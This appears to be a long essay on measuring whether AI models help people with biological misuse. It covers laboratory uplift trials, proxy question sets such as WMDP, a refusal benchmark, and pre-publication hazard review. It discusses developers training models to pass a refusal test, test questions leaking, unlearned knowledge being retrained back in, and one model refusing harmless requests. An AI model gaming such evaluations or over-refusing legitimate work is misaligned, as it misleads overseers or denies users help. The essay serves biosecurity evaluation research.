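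The researchers gave participants goals without instructions. To grow cells, for example, they had to find out how, choose the supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and deliver samples that met a numerical standard. Firewalls blocked the internet group from using AI tools, and both groups could read online forums but not post questions. The staff who scored the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

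Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core sequence of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, a significant difference. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate stages, and for 21 of them, more people in the AI group reached the stage than in the internet group.

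Because so few people finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together after the trial. They estimated that AI access made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.42 times as likely. Under the model, the true ratio has a 95% probability of being between 0.74 and 2.62. AI may therefore have reduced success by a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half, though a modest benefit is more likely than either. The estimated ratio for the core sequence was 1.32. If 6.6% of people finish with the internet alone, about 8.7% would finish with AI.

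The estimate of 1.42 for success on a new task assumes that the five tasks are a sample from a larger family of similar tasks, and that the new task belongs to it. Making a dangerous virus may or may not belong to that family, and the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 doesn't account for this uncertainty. If the match is poor, the real uncertainty is wider than that.

Hong and colleagues published their tasks, materials, exact pass marks, registered plans and analysis code, which is enough for another laboratory to run much the same trial. The data they list as available don't include participants' conversations or laboratory notebooks. They don't explain why, and privacy is as plausible a reason as security. Their advisory board approved publication after assessing the risks.

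The researchers justify the proxy tasks on the grounds that they require dexterity, sterile technique and the ability to follow a procedure over several days, and that the core three follow the essential path for producing a virus. They also acknowledge that participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, that the DNA assembly was simpler than real work, and that nobody had to join the steps together. Other descriptions of the trial omit these qualifications. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the laboratory's plain-language summary, calls the core tasks "necessary to synthesize a virus from scratch". By May, Hindustan Times was describing novices in the trial as "able to synthesise a virus". Those novices had produced a harmless virus from ready-made DNA and separately shown that they could assemble other DNA.

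### What success and failure on a proxy show

In principle, failure on a proxy is stronger evidence than success. If a dangerous procedure requires every skill in the proxy and several others, a person who can't do the proxy can't do the dangerous procedure either, while a person who can has shown only some of the skills needed. The nine people who finished Active Site's core sequence did not show that they could have bought the materials unnoticed, equipped a room or worked with an unfamiliar and dangerous organism.

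People can fail these tasks for reasons other than a lack of skill. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review by the research organisation Epoch AI, points out that a trial may be too short and its participants less determined than a real attacker. Active Site's volunteers worked four hours a day for eight weeks and weren't allowed to study at home. An attacker might also find a route that avoids the difficult skill.

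Uplift studies compare people who have AI with people who don't, and a result of "no difference" can mean that the AI didn't help, that the task was too hard for both groups, or that it was easy for both. Active Site's core sequence seems to have been too hard for both groups. At Los Alamos, three of the five people without AI eventually finished, which left the ChatGPT group little room to do better. A reader should check the control group's success rate before interpreting the difference between the groups.

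A large difference between the groups on the proxy task might not carry over to the dangerous one. Instructions for routine techniques are all over the internet, and both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most useful resource. A control group trying a rarer technique would have fewer videos to learn from, but the model might also have learned less about it, so it isn't clear whether the difference would grow or shrink. Models are also less likely to refuse a harmless request. The Active Site trial ran with the safety classifiers switched off, so it showed little about the help an ordinary customer would get.

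A study's participants are part of the proxy too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Hindustan Times much the same about people with advanced degrees. Half of Active Site's participants came from biological fields, but the trial admitted nobody with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and the Los Alamos volunteers had none. A weak result in either study therefore offers limited reassurance about people with substantial laboratory training.

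Forecasters in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* estimated that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. They seem to have discounted the laboratory result heavily, which makes sense given everything the proxy tasks leave out. The estimate is a judgement, since there is no outbreak record to check it against.

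### How a poor proxy shows itself

The control group's results show whether a task is too easy or too hard. The Los Alamos task was too easy, and the researchers concluded that their procedure didn't separate the groups well. Before their trial, Hong and colleagues used pilot runs to estimate how many people would succeed. The table compares those estimates with the actual results. They report the results for DNA assembly and virus production as differences and ratios, and the percentages are calculated from these.

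| Task | Internet only, assumed | Internet only, observed | With AI, assumed | With AI, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
| DNA assembly | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 11.8% | 63% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The pilot results were a very poor guide to two of the three tasks, so the trial lost most of its statistical power. Outside experts and experienced forecasters made better predictions but still expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. Hong and colleagues also say that cell culture proved much easier than anticipated, though the result was close to their pilot figure. They had expected beginners to need a mentor to learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells by eye.

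Pass marks can also be wrong. On the second day, the researchers relaxed the standard for moving on from the pipetting test because so few people were meeting it. After the trial, but before they knew who was in which group, they lowered the pass mark for virus production to match what their own staff could achieve with the small amounts of DNA provided. Such changes are reasonable if researchers make them while blinded and report them, as they did here. The changes also show why trained people should attempt a task before the participants do.

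A missing bottleneck is harder to notice because the results look normal. Ho and Berg warn that a trial can overstate uplift if the task is too simple, or if the laboratory supplies equipment that a real attacker would struggle to obtain. Active Site provided a complete laboratory, so its trial didn't test whether AI would help anyone get one. Active Site states this limitation, but a summary with only the completion rates would lead readers to assume that the trial covered the whole process.

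Researchers can also misidentify a task's bottleneck when they score the results. In the Active Site trial, 60 people in the AI group requested materials for DNA assembly. The original scoring credited 56 of them with choosing the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez et al., 2026) re-examines the participants' notebooks and conversations and finds that many had requested the right pieces of DNA along with others. In their last attempt, 27 people had used a wrong combination and another four had used the wrong method. That left 29 whose materials and method could have worked, and 12 of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate that the original scoring implied.

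The AI models had often given the wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that part of the trial's low uplift came from errors that models released in 2026 no longer make. They acknowledge that they can't know whether the other 31 people would have failed at the bench anyway, so 41% is the most favourable figure. The reanalysis is also not fully independent, because Hong and colleagues thank one of its authors, Jon Sanders, for help with the original trial. Even so, the reanalysis weakens the popular reading of the trial as proof that manual skill protects the public.

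Manual skill is part of what biologists call tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Text-based tests mostly leave it out, which is the main argument for laboratory trials. But Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that the term covers too much. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic techniques such as pipetting in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, but needs weeks to months to learn to carry out a whole procedure reliably and years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures.

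Active Site's figures fit the lower end of that scale. Half of the internet group had passed the pipetting test after about three days. Half had passed cell culture after about 45 days, compared with 31 days in the AI group. An eight-week trial can therefore test whether AI speeds up routine skills, but it can test very little about expert judgement. Jia and colleagues infer that inexperience is a weak barrier to misuse, citing the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022. Most of those graduates had teachers and equipped laboratories, so the number is better evidence that people can learn these skills than that they can learn them alone. Jia and colleagues also mention amateurs with home laboratories, who are better evidence of learning alone but are few in number.

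### How precisely to describe the match

The more fully researchers explain why a harmless task resembles a dangerous one, the more they reveal about the dangerous one. A paper that paired each exercise with the corresponding step in making a named pathogen would amount to a training course with safe practice materials. If it also reported where beginners failed and how they overcame the difficulty, an attacker would learn which steps to rehearse. The pairing would be an information hazard even if every technique were in textbooks.

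Neither study publishes a pairing of this kind. Hong and colleagues describe the general process and the skills it requires, and their techniques are common in ordinary research, so their step-by-step failure rates reveal little sensitive information. But without a pairing, a virologist can judge from the paper whether the five tasks cover the general process, but not how well they would predict success with any particular virus. That seems a fair tradeoff for a claim about AI models in general. If a developer cited the same trial as evidence that a model couldn't help with a specific agent, reviewers would need to privately examine a detailed comparison between the tasks and work with that agent.

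Publishing full detail about the proxy itself is much safer, and it has already proved useful. Because the DNA problem was harmless, Rodriguez and colleagues could print the correct answer and explain how the models got it wrong. With a real pathogen, they would have had to withhold the evidence for their main point. Once published, though, the answer may end up in later models' training data, so a future trial would need a new problem of similar difficulty. The Active Site pilots show how hard it is to judge difficulty in advance.

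### Newer trials

Hindustan Times reported in May that Active Site had scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026. Reflection says in its November report on Beam that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Also in November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described greater uplift from newer models as a possible result of future studies. For now, the largest public laboratory evidence concerns models from mid-2025.

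Trials of this kind are slow, and models change while the results are being written up. Four new leading models with better biological abilities came out in the six months Active Site took to publish. In a commentary published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, a senior member of the trial team asks whether a novice can use AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. No laboratory can run a 153-person trial to answer that question for every new model. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose running one or a few large trials, perhaps through a consortium, to find exactly where AI helps, and turning those points into tests that researchers can run on each new model. Someone would then have to check both that the tests match the proxy task and that the proxy task matches the dangerous one.

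## Building question sets that leave out sensitive knowledge

Because laboratory trials are slow, developers mostly test for dangerous biological knowledge with written questions that a computer can grade. In a June 2025 review, Ho and Berg found that such question sets made up about 40% of the biological evaluations Anthropic reported, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

A question about dangerous knowledge is harder to publish than one about a harmless laboratory task, because the hazardous fact has to appear in the question, the possible answers or the key. Researchers usually avoid this by writing proxy questions, which come close to hazardous knowledge without containing it.

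*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the best-documented set of this kind, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), was built. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, of which 1,987 are on cyberattacks, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000. The team included people from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that also makes the Virology Capabilities Test.

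Li and colleagues wanted a public question set because developers' own tests were private and each covered only a few routes to an attack. Outside researchers therefore had no way to measure the safeguards they hoped to improve. The team was most interested in "unlearning", a safeguard that trains a finished model further until it can no longer use what it learned about a subject.

### From a threat model to a question

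Li and colleagues began with a threat model for each field. In biology, it starts with choosing an agent, continues through repeated designing, building and testing, and ends with release. In cybersecurity, it has four stages, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a computer after breaking in. In chemistry, it follows an attacker from buying materials to using the weapon. The researchers then asked what an attacker would need to know at each stage.

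Li and colleagues used these models to decide how many questions each subject got. More than 60% of the cyber questions concern finding weaknesses and writing code to exploit them. They considered this the hardest stage, and thought that once someone has packaged an exploit, many less skilled people can use it. In biology, they concentrated on agents that could cause a pandemic. They covered release only through the history of past weapons programmes, and because of the risk they added no questions about releasing a pandemic agent. An AI model's score is therefore a poor measure of its knowledge of that stage.

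Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is general science and computing, which a model should keep. The middle level is expert knowledge, such as advanced virology, that is useful to both researchers and attackers. The highest is material that would directly help an attacker, such as instructions for making a particular weapon. WMDP draws its questions from the middle level.

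Within it, the writers looked for three relationships to the dangerous material:

- A precursor is something a person has to understand first. Research on making known pathogens more dangerous, for example, is a precursor to developing new ones.
- A neighbour lies close to the boundary of what is safe to publish. In chemistry, a single topic such as synthesis contains both harmless and very dangerous questions, so the writers approximated the dangerous ones with questions from near the boundary.
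- A component is one part of a weapon. A cyberweapon has several, and the writers chose those with mainly offensive uses, because removing defensive knowledge from a model would hurt the people who protect networks.

Each relationship rests on an assumption. Precursor questions work only if an attacker can't skip the earlier knowledge. Component questions show whether a model knows the parts, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high score may be unable to combine them in the right order. The assumption behind neighbour questions is probably the weakest, since a model may know the material just short of the boundary but not what lies beyond it. If a developer removed only the most dangerous texts from the training data, its model could do well on neighbour questions and badly on questions about the sensitive material itself. WMDP would then overstate the model's danger.

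### Removing sensitive questions

At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. Separately, the team asked specialists to flag anything they considered sensitive by their own risk models, and immediately dropped any flagged question. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts judged whether each question in those fields was sensitive. Finally, outside lawyers checked the set against US export-control law.

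Dropping a question whenever one reviewer objects is a sensible rule for a set this large, because losing a harmless question out of thousands matters less than permanently putting a sensitive one online. The rule can't help if every reviewer misses the problem, and Li and colleagues don't estimate how often that happened.

The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, which announced the first version, describes a set of 4,157 questions, 489 more than the current one. Whatever the reason for the cut, publication can't be undone, because anyone who downloaded the first version still has all of its questions.

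After review, the team considered 122 biology questions too sensitive to publish, about one for every ten it released. It kept these as a held-out private set and used them to check whether the public questions were a good proxy for the sensitive ones.

### What the private set shows

The check used one small open model, Zephyr-7B. Before knowledge removal, it answered 63.7% of the public biology questions correctly. Afterwards it answered 31.2%, not far above the 25% it would get by guessing. Both times, it scored about the same on the private questions. Li and colleagues concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

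This is weak evidence, partly because 122 questions are too few. If a model's true accuracy is 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 122), or about 4.4 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the private score could be 9 points too high or too low by chance. A margin of 5 points would require about 370 questions, and a margin of 3 points about 1,000.

The larger problem is that testing one model before and after the removal gives only two points to compare, so any test that the removal damaged would appear to track WMDP. The same procedure also cut Zephyr-7B's score on the virology section of a standard general-knowledge exam from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would produce. By the same reasoning, ordinary virology questions would count as a proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. The college biology score fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%, so the procedure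 seems to have removed virology knowledge in general along with the dangerous part.

The comparison does support the Center for AI Safety's narrower claim, made in its announcement, that removal based on public material also removes knowledge that the private questions test. That is useful to people building safeguards. Determining which of two models is more dangerous requires separate evidence that models with higher public scores also have higher private scores.

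Li and colleagues could have begun to collect this evidence. They had public biology scores for two larger open models, Yi-34B (75.3%) and Mixtral-8x7B (74.8%), and for OpenAI's GPT-4 (82.2%). They didn't test GPT-4 on the private questions, perhaps because that would have meant sending the questions to another company, but researchers can run open models on their own computers. A chart of public against private scores for several dozen models would be much stronger evidence, and it wouldn't reveal any of the private questions.

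### Shortcuts in the public questions

Because the WMDP questions are public, other researchers could check them for faults, and they found some serious ones. The longest option in a multiple-choice exam is often the right one, since the examiner has taken care to make it accurate. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest answer is correct 42% of the time in the biology part of WMDP. Options such as "all of the above" are usually correct too.

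The same paper reports that a small Google model got 172 questions right no matter how the researchers ordered the options. When they showed it only the options, it still got 39 of the 172 right in every order.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest check of this kind in *Deep Ignorance*. They had trained models on data with dual-use biology filtered out, and needed to know whether a low WMDP score meant the models lacked that knowledge. They gave three larger models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three chose the correct answer on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected from random guessing.

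Some of the 405 questions may still test knowledge. If only one of four statements about a virus is true, a model that knows virology can pick it without seeing the question. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for these correct answers, at least for one of the three models, because its training data ended before WMDP came out.

O'Brien and colleagues then scored their own models separately on the 405 guessable questions and the other 868. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

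| Model's training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | Remaining 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strictly filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

On the full set, filtering seems to have lowered the model's biology score by about 13 points. On the cleaned set of 868 questions, the drop was about 8.5 points, so about a third of the apparent effect came from questions that a model could answer without reading them. The conclusion still holds, but anyone who has quoted a WMDP biology score from the full set should probably recalculate it. O'Brien and colleagues also made a 1,076-question version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others. They left out 197 questions that make no sense without the full list of options.

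Shortcuts weaken the private-set check as well. The private questions were written through the same process, so they probably have the same flaws, such as correct answers that are longer than the wrong ones. Two sets with the same flaws would give similar scores even if they tested quite different knowledge.

Another remedy is to remove the multiple-choice options. OpenAI did this with a set of already harmless questions that ask the model to find an error introduced into a common published laboratory procedure. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI rewrote 108 of these as short-answer questions and gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42%, and none of the models OpenAI tested reached that score. However, someone has to grade written answers, and Ho and Berg question what such a test measures, since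 a real attacker could look up the correct procedure.

### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. GPT-4 scored 82.2% on the biology part of WMDP when the set came out, which left later models little room to score higher. Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that models clearly exceeded human experts on most publicly described biology sets, including WMDP. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI in the sciences, cites a comparison of 27 leading models in which several matched or beat experts on WMDP's biology questions.

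Li and colleagues based many biology questions on open-access papers, which were probably in the models' training data, and warned that a model could pass by memorising facts.

High scores are also hard to interpret because many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz more than a real task, according to Ho and Berg. They say this may be because the set was designed to test knowledge removal. They argue that a poor score on such a set is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a good score is highly ambiguous. If so, developers can no longer learn much from WMDP about a leading model, which will score well whatever its practical abilities. The set still works for confirming that a model doesn't know something, which is what O'Brien and colleagues used it for.

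### Keeping every question private

The Virology Capabilities Test, a 322-question set from 2025, deals with both problems by being harder and by keeping its questions unpublished. Many of the questions include images. Although the questions are private, they are still proxies, because the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. SecureBio and its partners published the method and results, and developers run the questions on their own models.

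Guessing rarely works in this format. According to Zhang and colleagues, each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects exactly the true ones. There are 16 possible combinations with 4 statements and 1,024 with 10, so random guessing would score at most about 6%, compared with 25% on WMDP. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them.

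This makes a high score more informative than one on WMDP. Ho and Berg say that beating experts on such a difficult test lends special credibility to the idea that models could help amateurs, but they remain sceptical of inferring uplift from any multiple-choice test. Active Site's laboratory trial found no significant benefit from models of the same period, which gives their caution some support.

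Later results come mainly from the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a companion test that SecureBio also keeps private. Reflection tested 13 models on it, and all of them scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the expert reference score of 31%. The top five scores spanned only one percentage point, so the test may already be losing its power to rank the best models, even though no model is near 100%.

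Scores on private sets are also hard to compare across reports. The original Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions. Reflection describes a full set of 279 and used the 107 that don't need images. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model for programming, uses a text-only version with 101 questions. OpenAI's card for gpt-oss reports results on 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio, for which the average human score was 40%, nearly twice the figure for the original test. Scores labeled "virology troubleshooting" in two reports may therefore not be on the same scale. With about 100 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, which is wider than most of the gaps between leading models.

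Unpublished questions can still leak. Every expert who takes the test to set the human baseline sees some of the questions, and so does every developer that runs them. When OpenAI let its models browse the web during testing, it blocked a list of sites, used a program to look for signs of cheating, and had people review every case the program flagged. A report that gives a score on a private question set should describe such precautions, because a model that finds the answers online will seem to know more than it does.

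The main drawback of keeping a question set private is that outsiders can't find its faults. O'Brien and colleagues discovered WMDP's guessable questions because anyone could download them. If the Virology Capabilities Test has a similar flaw, only SecureBio and the developers with access can notice it. SecureBio could give an independent team the questions under a confidentiality agreement and publish the team's findings, such as how well models do when they see only the statements. Like the chart of public and private scores, this would disclose nothing about the content.

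### Sorting requests by risk

WMDP and the virology test measure what a model knows. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, measure what a model is willing to tell a user. Their set, which comes from SecureBio and dates from July 2026, consists of 542 requests of the kind a user might type, in three groups:

- 249 requests concern a narrow band of knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe. Marshall and colleagues recommend that developers remove it from training data and that models refuse to discuss it with general users.
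- 149 concern dual-use research, which verified scientists should be able to ask about. The paper calls this group "Biomedical DURC", so the old federal label is still in use even though US policy dropped it the same month.
- 144 concern ordinary biology, and a model should always answer them. Ten of the 24 themes in this group are close to the boundary, such as the history of biological weapons or the principles of laboratory safety.

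Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the requests. Each request went through three rounds of expert review and needed unanimous approval. The researchers then used AI models to look for gaps in coverage, and the specialists wrote more requests to fill them. A separate label marks the 174 requests that involve officially regulated pathogens and toxins, so a developer can apply stricter rules to those alone.

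The three groups address a weakness in WMDP's scheme, which has only one level between general science and weapons instructions. Removing knowledge at that level also removed ordinary virology. BioTIER lets a developer test for both too little and too much refusal, because a model that refuses everything will fail the third group. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the groups are still a matter of judgement.

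Each request went to 52 models ten times, and three of those models judged, by majority vote, whether a reply contained what the user had asked for. Refusal rates on the first two groups ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, but it also refused more harmless requests than any other model, answering only 76.3% of them, while most models answered more than 98%. Its mistakes were mainly on themes close to the boundary.

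The scores go out of date quickly. When the researchers repeated the test on four models in July, a few weeks after the first run, three models' scores on the requests they should refuse had changed by 12 to 28 points, some up and some down. Only Claude Opus 4.8 stayed the same. Anyone who cites a refusal rate should give the date of the test.

A refusal test needs no answer key, an advantage the paper doesn't discuss. The requests reveal what worries specialists, but nobody has to write down the dangerous answers. The models' replies can still be dangerous, however. Fifty-two models answered 398 sensitive requests ten times each, producing about 207,000 replies. Many were refusals, but the others may be the most hazardous material in the project. The test also doesn't check whether a reply is correct, so a model that confidently gives useless advice counts as a failure. Marshall and colleagues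 therefore call the result an upper limit on access to information and don't treat it as a measure of uplift.

Marshall and colleagues made mixed choices about publication. They offer the data on request to organisations with a record in AI safety research, and print nine sample requests, three from each group. They found one high-risk theme that most of the 52 models always answered and identified it only by a code, so developers learn that a gap exists without others being directed to it. But they rank all 52 models by name, despite the Frontier Model Forum's advice about capable but poorly safeguarded models. They want the public ranking to put pressure on developers, and argue that one strict model protects nobody while a permissive one of similar ability is available. This argument is reasonable for models whose developers can still tighten the safeguards, but weaker for open models,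 which others have already copied and which made up much of the lower half of the ranking.

### Does a public list help attackers?

Someone could object that even if each question in WMDP is harmless by itself, 1,273 of them, sorted by topic and approved by biosecurity specialists, show what those specialists consider relevant to a weapon. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, and checking questions one at a time doesn't catch it.

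Li and colleagues raise the objection in an appendix, where they write that the set "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use" and reply that they reduced this risk by removing sensitive information. That answers only part of the objection, because it also concerns what the remaining content points to. They give a better reply earlier in the paper, where they say they consulted outside biosecurity experts on which areas of biology to include. They chose areas they thought would add little risk if published, and acknowledged that a public set couldn't list every area of concern.

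*RippleBench* (2025), a study of how knowledge removal affects neighbouring subjects, gives some idea of how much the list reveals. A program reduced the 1,273 biology questions to 584 topics, then used Wikipedia articles on those and related topics to generate 352,961 new questions. Anyone could extract the topics the same way, but they lead to encyclopedia articles, and an attacker gains very little from learning that specialists worry about famous pathogens. The 122 private questions would help an attacker more, because they show what specialists consider too sensitive to publish. The same is true of the top group in BioTIER, and in both cases the researchers kept the full set private.

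The other worry is that someone could use the material to train dangerous knowledge into a model. The questions alone are poorly suited to this because they are few and mostly cover textbook facts. The collection of papers behind the biology questions is more useful. Li and colleagues assembled it so that others could test knowledge removal, and it contains more than 24,000 documents on subjects that specialists thought a model should forget. Researchers, including O'Brien and colleagues, have also trained models on it to see whether removed knowledge would come back. Li and colleagues found that training a model on their cyber material restored the knowledge they had removed from it.

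The papers in the biology collection come from a public database, so the risk comes from having them already selected. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP shares the collection only with people who register and apply for access. Keeping the questions open while placing some control on the collection seems like the right level of caution, though a registration form won't stop a determined person with a plausible story.

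Developers may also train a model to score well on a test, for example by teaching it to refuse requests that resemble BioTIER's while leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged. Marshall and colleagues therefore withheld some requests from the start. If a model later refuses far more of the requests that developers have seen than of the withheld ones, it has probably learned the test.

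## Expert review before publication

A paper can be harmful even if its tasks were harmless and its questions were filtered. A draft may quote a model's reply, describe an error that graders saw in many attack plans, or show which model has the weakest safeguards. Researchers who have spent months on a study may no longer notice such passages, so other people have to read the draft before publication.

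### Who reviews, and when

Different specialists catch different problems. Biologists and chemists can tell whether a passage would help someone make a weapon, and security engineers can do the same for cyberattacks. People who test AI models can tell whether the methods section would let a reader bypass a model's safeguards the same way. Lawyers check export controls, confidentiality agreements and, for nuclear subjects, classification. Government bodies may be able to check a draft against facts that outsiders don't have.

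Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues describe a complete procedure in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper for RAND, an American research organisation. While writing the proposal, the project leader answers up to ten questions, usually in less than half an hour. If the project goes ahead, the team answers sixteen more within eight weeks of starting and no later than the midpoint. Before publication, the team answers both sets again, and managers look for hazards that nobody predicted.

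Managers can call in a board of internal and external experts when a hazard looks new, severe or hard to judge. The board may recommend full publication, publication without some details, restricted circulation or, rarely, not doing the research at all.

Atanda and colleagues write in one place that a "no" to the opening question ends the process, but in another that every approved project completes the longer form. An AI developer who copies the procedure should use the longer form every time, because a team can't know at the proposal stage what a model will produce.

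The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) recommends a biosecurity review only after a scientific evaluation, and only for proposals of high value, according to HSToday's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Issues Guidance for Funders on Assessing Biosafety and Biosecurity*. This saves reviewers' time, but NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* (2026) doesn't yet help with most AI misuse studies. Its instructions for research without laboratory work are still under development, so funders have to use other guidelines for that research.

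Each reviewer who receives the material adds to the risk that it will spread. An expert who advised Atanda and colleagues warned that information is very difficult to control once the government has it, even if officials share it only with those who need it. Researchers can reduce this risk by sending each specialist only the passages they can judge, as long as someone reads the whole draft.

### What reviewers judge

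If researchers ask reviewers only whether a draft is dangerous, each answer will depend on how cautious the reviewer is. Narrower questions make the answers easier to compare.

Reviewers should consider how specific the detail is. Reporting that a model helped someone fix a failed procedure gives an attacker very little, but publishing the model's advice may give them a lot. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (2026), Sharma, Singh and colleagues had an AI model score the titles and abstracts of biology preprints on 17 criteria, five of which concerned technical detail, such as exact quantities or production methods. When the model scored the same papers three times, it was least consistent on two of those five. Human reviewers may do better, but they would probably need to agree beforehand on examples of what is too specific.

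Availability also matters, and it is better judged by how long the attacker in the threat model would need to find a fact and recognise it as correct than by whether the fact is online. A specialist who has known the fact for years is a poor judge of this, so a non-specialist with a search engine and a time limit can give a more realistic estimate.

Facts that are harmless on their own can become hazardous when combined. A paper that gathers ten scattered findings, puts them in order and leaves out the dead ends saves an attacker part of the work. Reviewers will miss this if they approve passages one at a time or never see the appendix, the code or the team's earlier papers.

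The same problem makes deletion less reliable than it looks. In *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, Campbell, Herington and White (2026) found that omitting sensitive entries from a chemical dataset didn't stop a model from extrapolating to them from the rest. Deliberately adding errors in the sensitive region worked better. Nobody should add errors to a paper's results, but a reviewer can ask whether readers could work out deleted details from the remaining text.

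Reviewers need to judge severity separately from probability, because one who thinks an attack unlikely may otherwise pay too little attention to how many people it could kill.

The last consideration is defensive value, meaning who could use the information to protect people and whether they need it in print. Atanda and colleagues also ask teams to list benefits that are unrelated to the hazard and would be lost if the information were restricted. A review that ignores defensive value can increase the risk, as Lewis and colleagues think secrecy may have done in the botulinum case. In an AI misuse study, considering defensive value usually favours publishing the size of the effect and sending the exact prompts only to the developer.

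### A scoring matrix and three invented items

Some institutions turn these judgements into numbers. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Biosecurity Risk Assessment in the Life Sciences* (2023) includes a matrix of probability and impact. Atanda and colleagues' 2025 version has five levels of each and links the result to a publication decision.

The research team rates the likelihood of misuse in four questions, from 1 (almost no chance or very unlikely) to 5 (very likely or almost certain). It rates the consequences in another four, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The team averages each set, converts the averages to scores that fit the matrix, and finds the square where they meet. Each square belongs to one of four risk groups:

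| Risk group | Action |
|---|---|
| Low | Do the research, with no restriction |
| Intermediate | Do the research, and publish without hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research, but share results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Don't do the research |

Suppose an AI misuse study has produced a table of completion rates for harmless tasks, a summary of the errors graders often saw in attack plans, and a conversation in which a model solved a rare problem in a dangerous procedure. A team might score them like this:

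| Invented item | Likelihood answers | Consequence answers | Final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rates | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Summary of common errors | 3, 4, 3, 2 | 2, 2, 3, 1 | 3 and 2 |
| Conversation | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 5, 5, 4, 5 | 1 and 5 |

The completion rates score lowest on both likelihood and consequence, so the team can publish them. Atanda and colleagues give a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 as an example of intermediate risk. The team would report how often graders found errors but not what the errors were.

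The conversation is the hard case. Atanda and colleagues warn that unlikely but severe events can end up in the intermediate group, where the team would be free to publish an edited version. The probability scale is too coarse for such events because it merges the two lowest bands that US intelligence analysts use, so a score of 1 covers everything up to about 20%. If misuse of the conversation would kill 100,000 people, a probability of 0.01% means 10 expected deaths and a probability of 1% means 1,000, yet both score 1. Atanda and colleagues recommend calculating expected harm directly for unlikely but severe events, and I would do that for the conversation instead of relying on the matrix.

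Another problem is that answers of 5, 1, 1 and 1 average 2, which hides the 5. Averaging may be right if an attacker has to overcome all four obstacles, but it's wrong if overcoming any one would be enough. The matrix also leaves out benefits, so managers have to weigh them separately.

Atanda and colleagues tested their questions in a tabletop exercise and on existing RAND projects, but they don't report how often two teams would give the same project the same score. Until someone measures that, the scores are most useful for finding where reviewers disagree. Two reviewers who object to the same passage may find that one thinks misuse is likely while the other thinks only that its consequences would be severe, and those concerns call for different edits.

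### How many objections should remove an item

For a large set of questions, a matrix takes too long, and researchers can instead drop any item that at least one reviewer flags, as WMDP's makers did. Suppose three reviewers work independently and each catches 80% of hazardous items. All three would miss only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of hazardous items. But if each also wrongly flags 5% of harmless items, all three would pass only 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 85.7% of harmless items, and the other 14.3% would be dropped.

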